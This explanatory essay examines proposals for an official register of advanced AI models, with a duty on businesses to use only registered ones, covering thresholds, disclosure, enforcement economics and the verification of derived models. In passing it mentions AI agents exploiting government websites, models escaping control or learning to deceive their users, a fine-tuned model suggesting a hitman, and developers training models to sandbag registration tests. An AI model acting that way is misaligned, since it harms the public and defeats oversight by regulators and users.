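# Requiring businesses to use only registered AI models

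## What is the proposal to let businesses use only registered AI models?

A small group of scholars has proposed that governments keep an official register of advanced AI models and make it illegal for businesses to buy or use an advanced model that is not on it. The developer would have to give the government certain facts about a model before putting it on the market. The customer would have to check that the developer had done so, roughly as an American employer has to check that a new worker is legally allowed to work. Three texts, from 2023, 2024 and 2026, set out the idea, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield is an author of each. They agree on the core of the proposal but differ in places on who must follow the rule.

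### Models and how they reach a business

In this debate, an AI model is a large neural network such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It takes an input, such as a typed question that software has converted into numbers, performs an enormous amount of arithmetic on it, mostly addition and multiplication, and produces an output. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how the arithmetic goes. Training adjusts them by trial and error, using a large amount of data, until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. But engineers cannot predict what a model will do by looking at its weights, so outsiders depend on what the developer has learned from testing and chooses to tell them.

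Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell access through an API, a connection that lets the customer's software send requests over the internet to computers that run the model and get answers back. Other developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, but they may keep other parts private. Meta, for example, released the weights of its Llama 3 model but not the training data and code.

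A business may never deal with a model's developer. Cloud companies host models and rent them out, and software vendors build them into products, so a firm that buys a help-desk program may get a model with it without realizing. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) gives the example of the operator of a country's interbank payment system. The operator uses a vendor's model through a connection that a cloud company manages, in a data-centre region under foreign operation. The model sorts disputed transactions, drafts notes for investigators and calls on a few internal tools. Several firms in that chain could check a register, and the operator, which answers to a financial regulator, does not hold the model's weights. With an open-weight model, there may be no such chain, because a firm can download the file and keep running it on its own machines without anyone's help.

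### Registration, licences and the buyer duty

Registering a model means giving the government required information and having the model listed. It does not mean that an official has judged the model safe. A licence comes closer to that, because it is official permission that an applicant gets by meeting a standard. As McKernon, Glasser and colleagues explain in *AI Model Registries* (2024), licensing decides who may carry on an activity, such as practising medicine or manufacturing drugs, and it takes effect before a product reaches the market. They do not want the register to include licensing or mandatory standards, because they think the tests and best practices for AI safety are too immature for a government to enforce with confidence. Licensing would also need a dedicated agency and agreed criteria for testing models before sale, which would take months if not years to set up, according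 to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

The difference between registration and licensing matters in Washington. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework for leading developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Senate negotiators have moved in the other direction. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes their draft, which would put a duty of care on AI firms and give the government power to block unsafe models. That power is close to a licence. Under Hadfield's kind of register, a developer who fills in the form fully and truthfully is registered, however alarming the answers.

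The proposal combines a duty on developers to register their models with a duty on businesses to use only registered ones. A developer who doesn't register would therefore lose lawful customers even if no official noticed. A legislature can enact the first duty without the second. In March 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed legislation that adds registration requirements to the state's law on large AI developers, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

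### Three versions of the rule

The earliest text is a short commentary from July 2023, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that policymakers knew about such models only what the companies chose to disclose. They proposed national registers for models near or slightly above GPT-4's capabilities, with confidential disclosure by developers. Governments would then make it "unlawful to deploy or use the services of an unregistered model", and the ban would cover corporate, individual and government purchasers. If the next version of GPT fell within the rule, using it would be illegal until OpenAI had registered it. Hadfield had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018, Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the piece, and O'Reilly heads a technology publisher.

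In about sixty pages, the 2024 text by Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Hadfield turns the commentary into a design. For enforcement, they rely primarily on third parties refusing to use unregistered models, and secondarily on fines against developers. They cite as precedents the checks that banks make on customers' identities and pharmacies make on who wrote a prescription, and E-Verify, the American system for confirming that an employee may work in the country.

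*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, February 2026) restates the scheme and limits the duty to commercial purchasers of models and their services, who would face penalties if they failed to verify a valid registration. Under the 2023 wording, a private subscriber to an unregistered chatbot would also have broken the law. The change fits the view of McKernon and colleagues, who doubted that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a language model would be a good use of public resources and expected the rule to work best between businesses. A maker of phones, search engines or software that risks a fine has good reason to demand a guarantee from its model supplier, and large commercial contracts already contain similar guarantees.

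### Which models must register, and when

The authors want to catch the most advanced models and leave out thousands of low-risk ones. Ideally a government would do this by testing what each model can do. McKernon and colleagues judged the tests of 2024 inadequate and fell back mostly on size. In their example a model must be registered if it meets any of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic);
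- its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens (words or pieces of words, for a language model);
- at least 10^12 of its parameters are active while it runs;
- its training took at least 10^23 operations, and it either learned primarily from data on a high-risk field or has shown that it makes dangerous work in that field easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyber-attack, and a model's ability to copy or improve itself.

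They chose the thresholds to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. Such thresholds go out of date quickly. By the figures McKernon and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard was halving every eight or nine months. If that pace held for two years, a developer could match a 10^26 model of September 2024 with between a sixth and an eighth of the computing power, and the first condition would no longer apply to the new model. The authors expect the thresholds to need continual revision, and would replace or supplement the size measures with tests of capability once good tests exist.

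Developers would have to register a model before public deployment, meaning before they give members of the public access to it, through an API or directly. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline, and they concede that a model can do harm while still in the laboratory, for instance if it escapes control during a test or somebody steals its weights. But registration during development would demand much more of governments, and the information would be less reliable, since a developer cannot report the abilities of an unfinished model.

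The case for a duty that begins at deployment looks weaker after the summer of 2026. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point to badly designed experiments at AI companies that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so neither a duty that begins at deployment nor a duty on buyers would have covered them.

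A registry would also have to deal with models that have many versions. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and the name now covers at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register a family together and describe it by its most capable member on each measure. A new version would need a complete submission only if it beat the earlier best by some margin (they suggest 20 per cent); otherwise the developer would just report its name. A model released more than two years after the first registration would have to go into a new family, and developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. This arrangement suits a developer who controls every version, but it is less clear how it would apply when someone retrains weights that another developer has published.

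### What the developer discloses, and to whom

The entry consists mainly of things a competent developer should already know. McKernon and colleagues ask for:

- the number of parameters and the computing power used in training, each accurate to within 10 per cent;
- the amount of training data, to within 5 per cent, and its broad types;
- a high-level description of the model's design, and whether its weights, data or code are public;
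- the security measures that protect the weights;
- the results of any evaluations the developer has carried out;
- a few plain sentences on what the model does, and an account of how the developer monitors it after release.

The texts differ slightly on training data. The detailed 2024 recommendations leave out its source and copyright status, partly from fear that companies' resistance would defeat the register, while Hadfield (2026) includes the sources.

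The proposed scheme would require developers to disclose information about their models, but Hadfield states explicitly that they would not have to meet any standard to register. Developers would report any tests they had run, but would not have to run particular ones. They would not hand over the model's weights or training data. Hadfield presents the register as groundwork for whatever rules the evidence may later justify.

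Nearly all of this would be confidential. The register is meant to inform the state, and its proposers fear that publication would expose trade secrets or help people who want to misuse a model. Officials with approved access would see the full entry, and everyone else could look up only whether a given developer had registered a given model. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted this with the European Union's draft AI law of the time, which would have put details of such models in a public database. They suggested that the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register at first. The 2024 design keeps the work inside government so that officials build up expertise.

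A confidential form may be of little use if nobody checks it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), including Cuéllar, doubt that unreliable disclosures are useful. Finding misstatements takes auditors or whistleblowers, which cost money. Their cautionary example is the American nutrition label. Regulators stopped randomly sampling food, and the accuracy of about 500,000 labels came to depend largely on the food industry. The federal government has also struggled to list its own uses of AI. At most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses published the inventory that an executive order required.

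False entries are a serious problem for the buyer duty in particular, because customers can check that a developer has registered a model but not whether the entry is true. The proposal depends on officials and penalties to deal with false entries. Hadfield and colleagues say the penalties should include, at a minimum, removal from the register, which under a buyer duty would leave the developer without a lawful market.

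### Penalties and timing

McKernon and colleagues suggest graduated fines for users, from fixed sums or relatively small percentages for individuals and for minor violations by organisations to a substantial percentage of annual turnover for large organisations or major violations. Developers who failed to register would pay a share of turnover or a fixed daily fine. They give no specific rates but mention the European Union's data-protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global turnover. The duties on users could take effect six to twelve months after the register opens, leaving time to teach businesses about the rule and the certificates or logos that registered developers would display.

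A firm that uses a model below all the thresholds would not have to check whether it is registered. That is sensible, but a firm that finds no entry for a model cannot tell from the search alone whether the model is too small to need one or its developer ignored the law. McKernon and colleagues expect sellers to resolve this uncertainty by assuring large clients that a model is either registered or demonstrably outside the criteria. This seems workable where there is a seller with a reputation and assets to lose.

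### What the authors leave undecided

Hadfield leaves it to later technical work whether a buyer would check the registration once or every time its software calls the model. She also writes that suspending a registration could halt a model's use if "significant enough risks" came to light, but she doesn't say how large a risk would suffice or who would decide. This blurs the line between registration and licensing a little, because a developer doesn't have to meet a safety standard to register a model, but a government that removes one for being dangerous must be applying some standard, even if it is unwritten.

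The proposal does not settle whether a firm that downloads an open-weight model and uses it only for its own business processes must check the register. Hadfield raises the question and answers that it depends on the nature of the risks associated with such models. Read literally, the earlier texts suggest that it must, because the 2023 ban applies to anyone who deploys an unregistered model and the 2024 fines apply to organisations "using AI models in their business", though neither text discusses this case. Hadfield could leave the question open because the open-weight models she had in mind were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fell below the threshold. Developers now publish the weights of models far more capable than GPT-4, and a firm that runs one on its own computers has no supplier to ask for a guarantee.

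## Why put the duty on buyers as well as developers?

A government can fine developers that don't register their models. The argument for also putting a duty on buyers is that these fines may be rare, small or impossible to collect, whereas losing customers matters to any developer.

Lawyers call this kind of arrangement gatekeeping. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise private parties who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it, but can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He called this gatekeeper liability. The usual examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman also mentioned proposals to punish employers who hired unauthorised immigrants. Congress enacted such penalties later that year, and the proposers of an AI register now cite them as a precedent.

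### Is a company that buys AI a good gatekeeper?

A gatekeeper is useful if it can easily spot a breach, can stop the breach by refusing to cooperate, and loses little by refusing. A company that buys AI meets the first condition well but the other two less well.

A company buying an AI model can detect a breach by looking up the model's name in the register and finding no entry. This is easier than auditing for fraud, where an auditor has to work through a client's books and may still miss it. The check gets harder when it isn't clear which model a product contains, or when the seller says its model is too small to need registering.

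Refusal by buyers is a weaker form of enforcement. When a company turns down an unregistered model, the developer loses one contract but can still sell to the next company or to the public. A criminal who already has a copy isn't affected. The duty can work without stopping every sale, because its purpose is to get the developer to register, and for that it only has to make staying off the register more expensive than registering.

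Refusing an unregistered model is easier before a company signs a contract, when it can usually pick another. After it has built its software around one, switching may take months. The buyer may also gain from the breach if the unregistered model is cheaper, which makes the buyer less like Kraakman's accountant and more like an employer who saves money by hiring unauthorised workers.

Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists some familiar ways gatekeeping goes wrong. Gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing, they often depend financially on the people they are supposed to watch, and when several work on one transaction, some things go unchecked. All of these could happen with AI. A buyer might file a vendor's written assurance and never look at the register. A cloud company that earns a share of a developer's sales has a reason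 not to ask questions. And where a model passes through a cloud host and a software vendor before reaching the user, each firm may assume that another has checked it.

### What the developer stands to lose

A hypothetical example shows why the proposers like the idea. Suppose a developer has sales of $100 million a year, $80 million of it to businesses, and each dollar of lost sales cuts its profit by 50 cents. Registering would cost it $2 million a year, counting staff time, lawyers and the nuisance of official attention. The fine for not registering is 4 per cent of sales, or $4 million, and the authorities catch and fine one offender in twenty each year.

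The expected fine is then 5 per cent of $4 million, or $200,000 a year. A developer that cares only about money would stay off the register and be $1.8 million better off. To deter it with fines alone, the government would have to catch half of all offenders every year or raise the fine to $40 million.

Even one in twenty may be optimistic. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, and those who report late can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55 per cent of sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Officials had nonetheless avoided punishing anyone.

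If buyers also have a duty to use only registered models, and those who account for three quarters of the developer's business sales obey it, the developer loses $60 million of sales and $30 million of profit, which is 150 times the expected fine. Each 1 per cent of business sales lost reduces its profit by $400,000, so it does better to register even if only about 4.5 per cent of those sales are at risk.

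The example favours the proposal by assuming that registering costs little. A developer that feared registering would lead to restrictions costing it $35 million a year would register only if customers accounting for 87 per cent of its business sales refused to buy from it otherwise. A developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing would lose no sales by staying unregistered.

### What the buyer stands to lose

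Whether customers refuse depends on a calculation of their own. Take a company with a turnover of $50 million that spends $500,000 a year on a registered model and could get the same work out of an unregistered one for $300,000. If the fine for buyers is also 4 per cent of turnover, it risks $2 million. A purely calculating company would use the unregistered model whenever the yearly chance of a fine was below 10 per cent, because 10 per cent of $2 million is exactly the $200,000 it saves. The duty gets weaker as the saving grows:

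| Yearly saving from the unregistered model | Yearly chance of a $2 million fine needed to deter the buyer |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1% |
| $200,000 | 10% |
| $1 million | 50% |
| More than $2 million | No chance is high enough |

Ten per cent is a lot for an offence that takes place inside a company's software. But most companies aren't this calculating. They worry about their reputation, their lawyers dislike deliberate breaches, and an insurer might refuse to cover them. So the break-even point is probably lower, perhaps much lower for a large listed company than for a struggling small one.

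How well the duty works also depends on why the unregistered model is cheaper. The developer in the example saves $1.8 million by not registering, or 2.25 per cent of its business sales. If it passed all of that on, a customer paying $500,000 would save about $11,000. Even a 5 per cent chance of a $2 million fine would cost that customer $100,000 on average, so the discount wouldn't make up for the risk. Discounts large enough to outweigh that risk would come from something else, such as a foreign subsidy or free weights. The duty would therefore probably work well with ordinary commercial sellers and badly where the unregistered model costs next to nothing.

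Many breaches would be careless rather than deliberate. Suppose that one in 200 of the models on offer is unregistered, that the authorities catch 5 per cent of the companies that use one, and that the penalty is $2 million. Skipping the check then costs a company an expected $500 per purchase, which makes a ten-minute check worthwhile but not one that takes a lawyer two days. If the rule succeeds and only one model in 2,000 is unregistered, the expected cost falls to $50, so buyers have less reason to check as developers' compliance improves. One remedy is to penalise buyers for failing to check, even if the model turns out to be registered. Hadfield's wording, which penalises buyers who fail to verify a registration, seems to allow for that.

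### Less work for the state, and reach abroad

The proposers claim that the duty would save the government work. McKernon and colleagues point to the American tax service, whose enforcement depends on how many auditors it can afford, and argue that a rule enforced by customers doesn't need the same enforcement apparatus. The numbers above partly support this claim. The government needs only enough customers to comply that staying off the register is unprofitable for developers, and large companies with compliance departments might be enough by themselves.

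But officials still have to check the entries themselves, and there may be many if the criteria for registration are loose. Guha and colleagues note that Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 models in 2023. They warn that requiring even a small share of them to register could overwhelm the system.

It also seems odd to recruit every business in the country to watch so few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems, and a regulator can find that many without help. Gatekeepers are more obviously useful when many potential wrongdoers have to go through relatively few of them, as when criminals need banks to reach the financial system.

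For this reason the second claimed advantage, reach over foreign developers, seems the better one. A government may have no way to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in the country, but it can enforce the rule against the company's customers there. Hadfield describes registration as becoming, in practice, a condition of access to the market.

How much a duty on buyers helps depends on the size of the market. With the cost and profit figures used above, a foreign developer that expects no fine would register only if it sold more than $4 million a year to the country's businesses. Below that it would do better to leave, and those businesses would lose the model. A small country could therefore end up with fewer models than a large one. McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments could recognise each other's registrations, so that one filing would cover several countries.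 This would lower the cost of registering, but only if the governments trust each other's registers.

Businesses would also have to take on the work that the state saves. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on large firms that regulators use as enforcers, describes how these firms write inspection rights into contracts with their business partners and pressure or punish those that break the rules. It considers this a promising tool for regulators short of money, but warns that bad design would create a large area of unaccountable authority. A bank or phone maker that had to check registrations could easily start demanding more than the law requires, and a small developer would have nobody to appeal to.

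### Do banks and employers show that it works?

The bank checks that McKernon and colleagues cite require a bank to verify who the customer is, assess what the customer does, and judge whether the money is legitimate, which is much more work than looking up a name. Banks can do this because they have compliance staff, a supervisor, and a licence they could lose. A bakery that uses a chatbot to answer its email has none of these. Hadfield's narrower comparison fits better. A bank that opens an account for a business has to check that the business is properly registered, which is about as simple as checking that a model is registered.

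Tuch says in passing that anti-money-laundering rules have proven effective, but he gives no figures. He mainly discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to copy the duty in those rules to report suspicions to a regulator. Under their proposal, gatekeepers who reported a client would be immune from later legal action if they continued to act in good faith.

If the buyer duty included a reporting option, a company that doubted a vendor's claim to be under the threshold could report the doubt, which is easier than deciding whether to cancel the contract. Buyers would also find it harder to protect themselves by not asking questions. Tuch worries that broad immunity for reporting would give a gatekeeper little reason to look further once it had filed a report, while under narrow immunity the report might be used as evidence that the gatekeeper knew something was wrong, and increase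 its liability. The buyer duty would also have to settle how broad the immunity should be.

The other main precedent is E-Verify, an online system that compares the details an employer enters for a new worker with government records. Federal law has long let most private employers choose whether to use it, though a few states, including Arizona, have made it compulsory. McKernon and colleagues present it as a requirement on employers, which makes it look like stronger evidence for a universal duty than it is. The penalties they mention are for *knowingly* hiring or keeping an unauthorised worker, so a careless employer has a defence that a careless AI buyer would not have under Hadfield's rule.

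An AI register would also share one of E-Verify's weaknesses. E-Verify can confirm that a name and number belong to someone who may work, but an unauthorised worker who borrows that person's details may pass, even though the employer has complied with the law. Similarly, a vendor could give a customer the name of a registered model and run a different one, and the customer would still have complied.

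### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who wrote their paper before Ball joined the White House science office, think rules for advanced AI should generally apply to companies rather than particular models. Their example is a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Its requirements could range from disclosure to supervision like that of nuclear power plants.

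One of their reasons is that powerful models are hard to define in law. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini. The smaller one beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations set as the threshold in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month. McKernon and colleagues use the same figure in the first of their conditions. Models of this kind also do better when they have more computing power to think with, which a threshold based on training does not count. It is also debatable whether the training total should include a failed run that the developer had to restart, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

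Any threshold also gives companies a reason to design around it. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just below the limit, as Guha and colleagues recount. A developer could likewise build a model that falls just below the threshold for registration, or train it to do badly on the tests that decide whether it must register.

The more serious objection to a buyer duty is that much of the danger involves no buyer. A foreign government might steal a developer's unpublished methods and build its own model with them, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep the developer's models under control. A developer might also use a powerful model itself, for instance to trade on financial markets, and never sell it. A regulator that supervises the whole company can ask about all of these risks. It can also require the company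 to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, which avoids arguments about when an altered model becomes a new one.

A buyer duty and company-based regulation could work together, though. A government could register developers, and a customer would only have to check that the company behind its model was on the list, which is much easier than checking a particular version. But companies below the spending limit would not have to be on the list. This would be a problem if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the leaders, which Ball and Ramakrishnan accept may one day happen. They admit that they have no very good answer. They write that strict rules on using and possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments.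 The buyer duty is a mild version of such a rule, since it covers only businesses and requires only registration, but it too might not work in one country alone.

### Regulating uses instead

Others would focus on how people use AI. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that the technology itself can't provide hard guarantees about its behaviour. They cite Anthropic's report in October 2026 that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. They propose rules for the use of AI systems and its consequences, through legislation and self-monitoring by companies. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing it at the leading developers, who can't be expected to do it alone.

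This is a strong point against relying on a register. A hospital and an advertising agency might buy the same registered model, and neither could learn from the register whether its own use was safe. The hospital's existing regulator is better placed to judge that. Guha and colleagues make the related point that controlling the materials for biological weapons might achieve more than registering language models, because search engines and public libraries also hold dangerous information and nobody has to register to use them. They were writing about the models of 2023, and the comparison with a library gets less convincing as models become more capable.

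Rules on use may also avoid a constitutional problem in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme for them anyway. A developer who had to register a model before publishing its weights might well object on free-speech grounds too, even though registration isn't licensing.

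One good reply is that customers can't see some of the risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a model has learned during training to deceive people, its users will generally have little ability to detect this, and they may be the ones it deceives. The other good reply is cost. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions materially affected people's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition of a decision as so broad that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

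A buyer duty is light by comparison. The company makes the same check whatever it plans to do with the model, and it doesn't have to answer technical questions that its supplier might struggle with. Hadfield compares general-purpose models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it. The comparison only partly fits, because electricity regulation sets standards for the supply and her register sets none for models. A company could meet the buyer duty and still use a registered model recklessly, so a government would also need rules on use.

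## How could a buyer tell whether a model is registered?

The check is easy when a company buys access to a leading model from the developer that trained it. The company looks up the model in the public part of the register and saves a copy of the entry, which takes a few minutes. Most large AI contracts would probably go like this.

### The check itself

McKernon and colleagues would give every model in the public part of the register a unique identifier, much as the US Food and Drug Administration numbers the medical devices it approves. Developers would also name each version and report whether it was on the market or withdrawn. The identifier would help buyers because a cloud company may sell a version under its own label, and a label such as "latest" may refer to a different version next month.

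McKernon and colleagues compare the digital certificate a registered developer would get with the certificates websites use. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, signed by an organisation the browser trusts, stating that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the bank's address. The server then proves that it holds the matching secret key. A fraudster can copy the bank's logo, but a fake server at the bank's address would trigger a browser warning.

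A registry office could sign a similar statement about a model. For a model that the buyer downloads, the statement could contain the model's identifier and a fingerprint of the weights file, which is a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. The buyer's software would compute the fingerprint of the downloaded file and check that the two match. With an API, the buyer never receives the file, so a certificate can show that the server belongs to the registered developer but not which model it is running.

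A supplier's warranty covers part of this gap. The supplier promises in the contract that the model is the one with the stated identifier, that it won't swap the model, and that it will tell the customer if the registration lapses. The warranty gives the buyer no new evidence, but it lets the buyer sue if the supplier breaks a promise. Its value depends on the supplier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers don't offer it. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17, and four of the services had already shut down by the time the paper was written. A warranty from most of these sellers would be worth very little.

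The customer's software could check the register at each API call and block the request if the model's identifier was no longer valid. Suspending a registration would then work as the off-switch that Hadfield wants, for example when one developer reports a dangerous capability that other developers haven't yet tested for.

Checking the register before every call to a model would be wasteful. A company that makes a million calls a day would send a million identical queries, and officials would learn how busy it was. If its software stored each answer for an hour, it would send only 24 queries a day, and a suspension would take effect within an hour. Alternatively, the office could issue certificates that expire after a day and stop renewing them for a suspended model. Buyers would then not have to contact the register, but a suspension could be delayed by up to a day.

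Somebody would also have to decide what happens when the register is offline. If the software blocks every request it can't check, a fault in one government office could stop AI systems across the country. If it lets them through, anyone who can cut the connection can defeat the off-switch. A grace period of a few hours seems a reasonable compromise, though a hospital or a payment system might need longer because a sudden halt could do more harm than the model would.

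### When there is no entry

A model may be missing from the registry only because it was too small to need registering. To check, the buyer would have to know how much computing power and data went into training it, which developers often keep private.

Even specialists can't always tell. The European Commission presumes that a model is "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the training threshold and another 126 that might be. Almost two in five of these models were therefore uncertain, and a purchasing department would be worse than Epoch AI at classifying them.

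A missing entry should worry a buyer more if the seller advertises the model as a rival to the leading ones. Suppose businesses can choose among 10,000 models, 100 of which are above the thresholds, and developers have registered 95 of those 100. Then 9,905 models have no entry, and only five of them, or about one in 2,000, are unlawful. Now suppose sellers advertise 120 of the models as rivals to the leading ones, including all 100 above the thresholds. Only 25 of these have no entry, and one in five of those 25 is unlawful.

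A regulator could therefore tell buyers to investigate only when an unlisted model performs about as well as registered ones. This is a crude test, because some small models do very well, but after a false alarm the buyer would only have to write to its supplier. Alternatively, developers below the thresholds could file a one-page declaration and get an "exempt" identifier. Buyers could then insist that every model have either a registered or an exempt identifier. But the office would have many more entries to handle, and even small developers would have to file something.

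The 2024 design's lower threshold for models that make dangerous work easier is harder on buyers. A company could lawfully use a small model for a year before an experiment showed that it helped with hacking, for example, which would bring it under the rule. The company would have no reason to search the register again, and checking it at each call wouldn't help, because the model would have no entry to suspend. The office would have to publish a list of models that should be registered but aren't, which small companies might find more useful than the register.

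### One registered model, many files

A file's fingerprint shows whether a download is an exact copy, but companies often use copies that aren't exact. Imagine a model with only three weights, 0.731, −0.248 and 0.056. Given the inputs 1, 2 and 3, it multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results:

0.731 − 0.496 + 0.168 = 0.403

Suppose someone rounds the weights to 0.73, −0.25 and 0.06 to save space. The answer becomes 0.41, which is close enough for most purposes. But the rounded file has a completely different fingerprint, because even the slightest change to a file produces an unrelated one. Engineers compress real models in a similar way, storing each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines.

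Suppose a developer registers a model with 70 billion weights, each of which takes up 16 bits. Other people then make their own versions:

| File | What somebody did to the original | Size | Same fingerprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered original | Nothing | 140 GB | Yes |
| 8-bit copy | Stored each weight less precisely | 70 GB | No |
| 4-bit copy | Stored each weight less precisely still | 35 GB | No |
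| Converted copy | Rearranged the file for a different program | 140 GB | No |
| Legal assistant | Trained it further on court decisions | 140 GB | No |
| Merged model | Averaged its weights with another model's | 140 GB | No |

If 20 companies each trained a registered model further and published the result in three sizes and two file formats, they would produce 120 files. The original in the same sizes and formats would make six more, only one of which would match the registered fingerprint. One entry on the register would therefore correspond to 125 unlisted files. Volunteers on model-sharing sites routinely produce such versions.

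Digital signatures could link altered copies of a model to the registered original. The developer would sign the original and any compressed copies it published. Anyone who altered the model would sign a short statement giving the fingerprints of the old and new files and describing the change. A buyer's software could follow these statements back until it reached a registered file. This would take little work, because a program can write the statements automatically. But a signature only proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The signer may be lying, and an anonymous signer can't be punished.

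The law would also have to specify when a model's registration still covers versions derived from it. Compressed versions should presumably stay covered. Further training is a harder case, because it can take an afternoon or account for most of the work behind the final model.

### When a modified model counts as new

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, so the EU has had to decide when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens if the modification significantly changes what the model can do, how general it is or how much systemic risk it poses. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

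If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a modifier becomes a provider by using more than 10^25 operations to change it. A firm that trained the model further on its own correspondence might use 3 × 10^20, a hundred-thousandth of the original figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, the guidelines supply fixed thresholds to use instead, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

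A buyer duty could use this test, which would make checking much easier for buyers. The legal assistant in the table would count as the registered model, so the buyer would only need to know which model it came from. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Hadfield mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a publicly available model further on examples of insecure computer code. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also suggested that a user who was unhappy with their spouse hire a hitman. That kind of training takes little computing power, so the result would count as the same model under the European test.

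The test also depends on who does the further training. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing power it uses. The same training by an outsider would create a new model once it passed the one-third mark, though the outsider's duties would cover only the modification. A buyer might therefore have to look up two entries, one for the original model and one for the changes.

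A 2026 case shows how a buyer could be unaware of which model a product is built on. In March, the company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as evidence of its own research ability. It didn't mention that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer found out within hours by passing Cursor's traffic through a debugging program and reading the model's identifier in an outgoing request. Cursor then confirmed it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports a Cursor executive's statement that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model came from Kimi.

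If that is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had, or nine times the European threshold. Composer 2 would then count as a new model, with Cursor as its provider. This seems sensible, since Cursor did most of the training and presumably knows the result best. But if buyers had to use registered models, companies could hide an unregistered one by training it heavily and registering the result under a new name. A customer who looked up Composer 2 would find a valid entry that didn't mention Kimi. Requiring each entry to name the model the developer started from could prevent this.

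It is also unclear how the registration thresholds would apply to such a model. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and another company added 9 × 10^25, the same ratio as in Cursor's case. Neither figure reaches the 10^26 threshold in the 2024 design, but the total does. To tell whether the model had to be registered, a buyer would need to know both figures and whether to add them.

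Customers may care about a model's origin for other reasons. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated Cursor's use of Chinese models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor has told the committees it will explore phasing out these models.

### Testing which model is answering

Cursor left the identifier in its traffic, but a dishonest supplier could send a false one. Buyers would then need to recognise the model from its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets out requirements for auditing a provider that advertises one model but may secretly run another, such as a smaller model from the same family, one from a different developer, or an altered copy. The audit should rarely flag an honest provider or miss a dishonest one, and it should still work when the provider tries to evade it.

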